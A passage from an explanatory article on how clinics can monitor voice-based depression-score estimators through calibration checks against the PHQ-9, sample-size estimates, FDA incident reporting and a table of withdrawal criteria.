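The easiest way to check whether an update has changed the scores is to rerun a fixed set of recordings after each one. If the old version scored a patient at 12 and the new one scores the same patient at 17, the patient may appear to have got worse. Therapists need to know about such a jump, even if the new score is more accurate.

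#### Repeated calibration checks

To check whether the tool still works for current patients, the clinic has to give the PHQ-9 to a random sample of them, flagged or not, and compare the results with the tool's estimates. Old recordings can't show this. Patients should complete the questionnaire at about the time of the estimate, because a therapist may act on a high estimate and reduce the patient's depression within a month.

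A shift in the average error is fairly easy to detect. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, as the Ash results suggest, about 200 patients give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift, and 50 are enough for a 2-point shift.

A fall in sensitivity takes far more work to detect. To have the same chance of noticing a drop from 71% to 61%, a clinic needs about 170 depressed patients. That means assessing about 340 people in a therapy service where half the patients are depressed, or about 2,000 in a general practice where 8.6% are. Few practices could do this alone, so makers would have to combine results from many clinics.

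If the tool starts to score severe patients 3 points lower and mild patients 3 points higher, the average can stay the same because the errors cancel out. The clinic should therefore check each severity band separately, particularly the severe one.

#### Incident reports

In the United States, medical device makers, hospitals and some other facilities must report certain harms and malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA encourages clinicians and patients to report problems too, but doesn't require it.

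This system works best when a device fails visibly. If a severely depressed patient gets an estimate of 8 and attempts suicide a week later, her therapist may never connect the two events. Clinics could make the connection by checking the most recent estimates whenever a patient attempts suicide, enters hospital or leaves therapy unexpectedly. They should also record false alarms that caused harm, such as an unnecessary call to a crisis team.

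Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about who should watch for problems. According to the FDA minutes, Jacobson thought developers should keep testing their own products while the agency audits how they do it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to open their systems to independent researchers, who could test them with simulated patients in crisis. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly. Outside testing looks especially useful for estimators, because researchers found the failures on other datasets by running published models themselves.

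#### Criteria for withdrawal

Before a clinic starts using the scores, it should decide what would make it stop. Once therapists are used to a tool and the clinic has paid for it, people will find reasons to wait for more data. Regulators do not appear to have set limits for depression estimators, so the figures below are only a reasonable starting point.

| Check | How often | Switch the scores off if |
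|---|---|---|
| Rerun a fixed set of recordings | Before every software change | The average estimate moves by more than 1 point, until the maker explains why |
| Compare estimates with the PHQ-9 in a random sample | Every three months | The average error has shifted by 2 points or more |
| Measure sensitivity, overall and by patient group | Every year, with results from many clinics | It is at least 10 percentage points below the validation study |
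| Count missing and indeterminate results | Every month | Their share has doubled |
| Review serious incidents | Within days | The software gave a patient someone else's score, or a therapist relied on a low estimate before a suicide attempt |

Switching off the scores is risky if therapists have stopped asking about symptoms because the software seemed to do it for them. A clinic that keeps giving the PHQ-9 to some patients will have a replacement ready if it switches off the scores or if the software's maker closes, as Kintsugi did.
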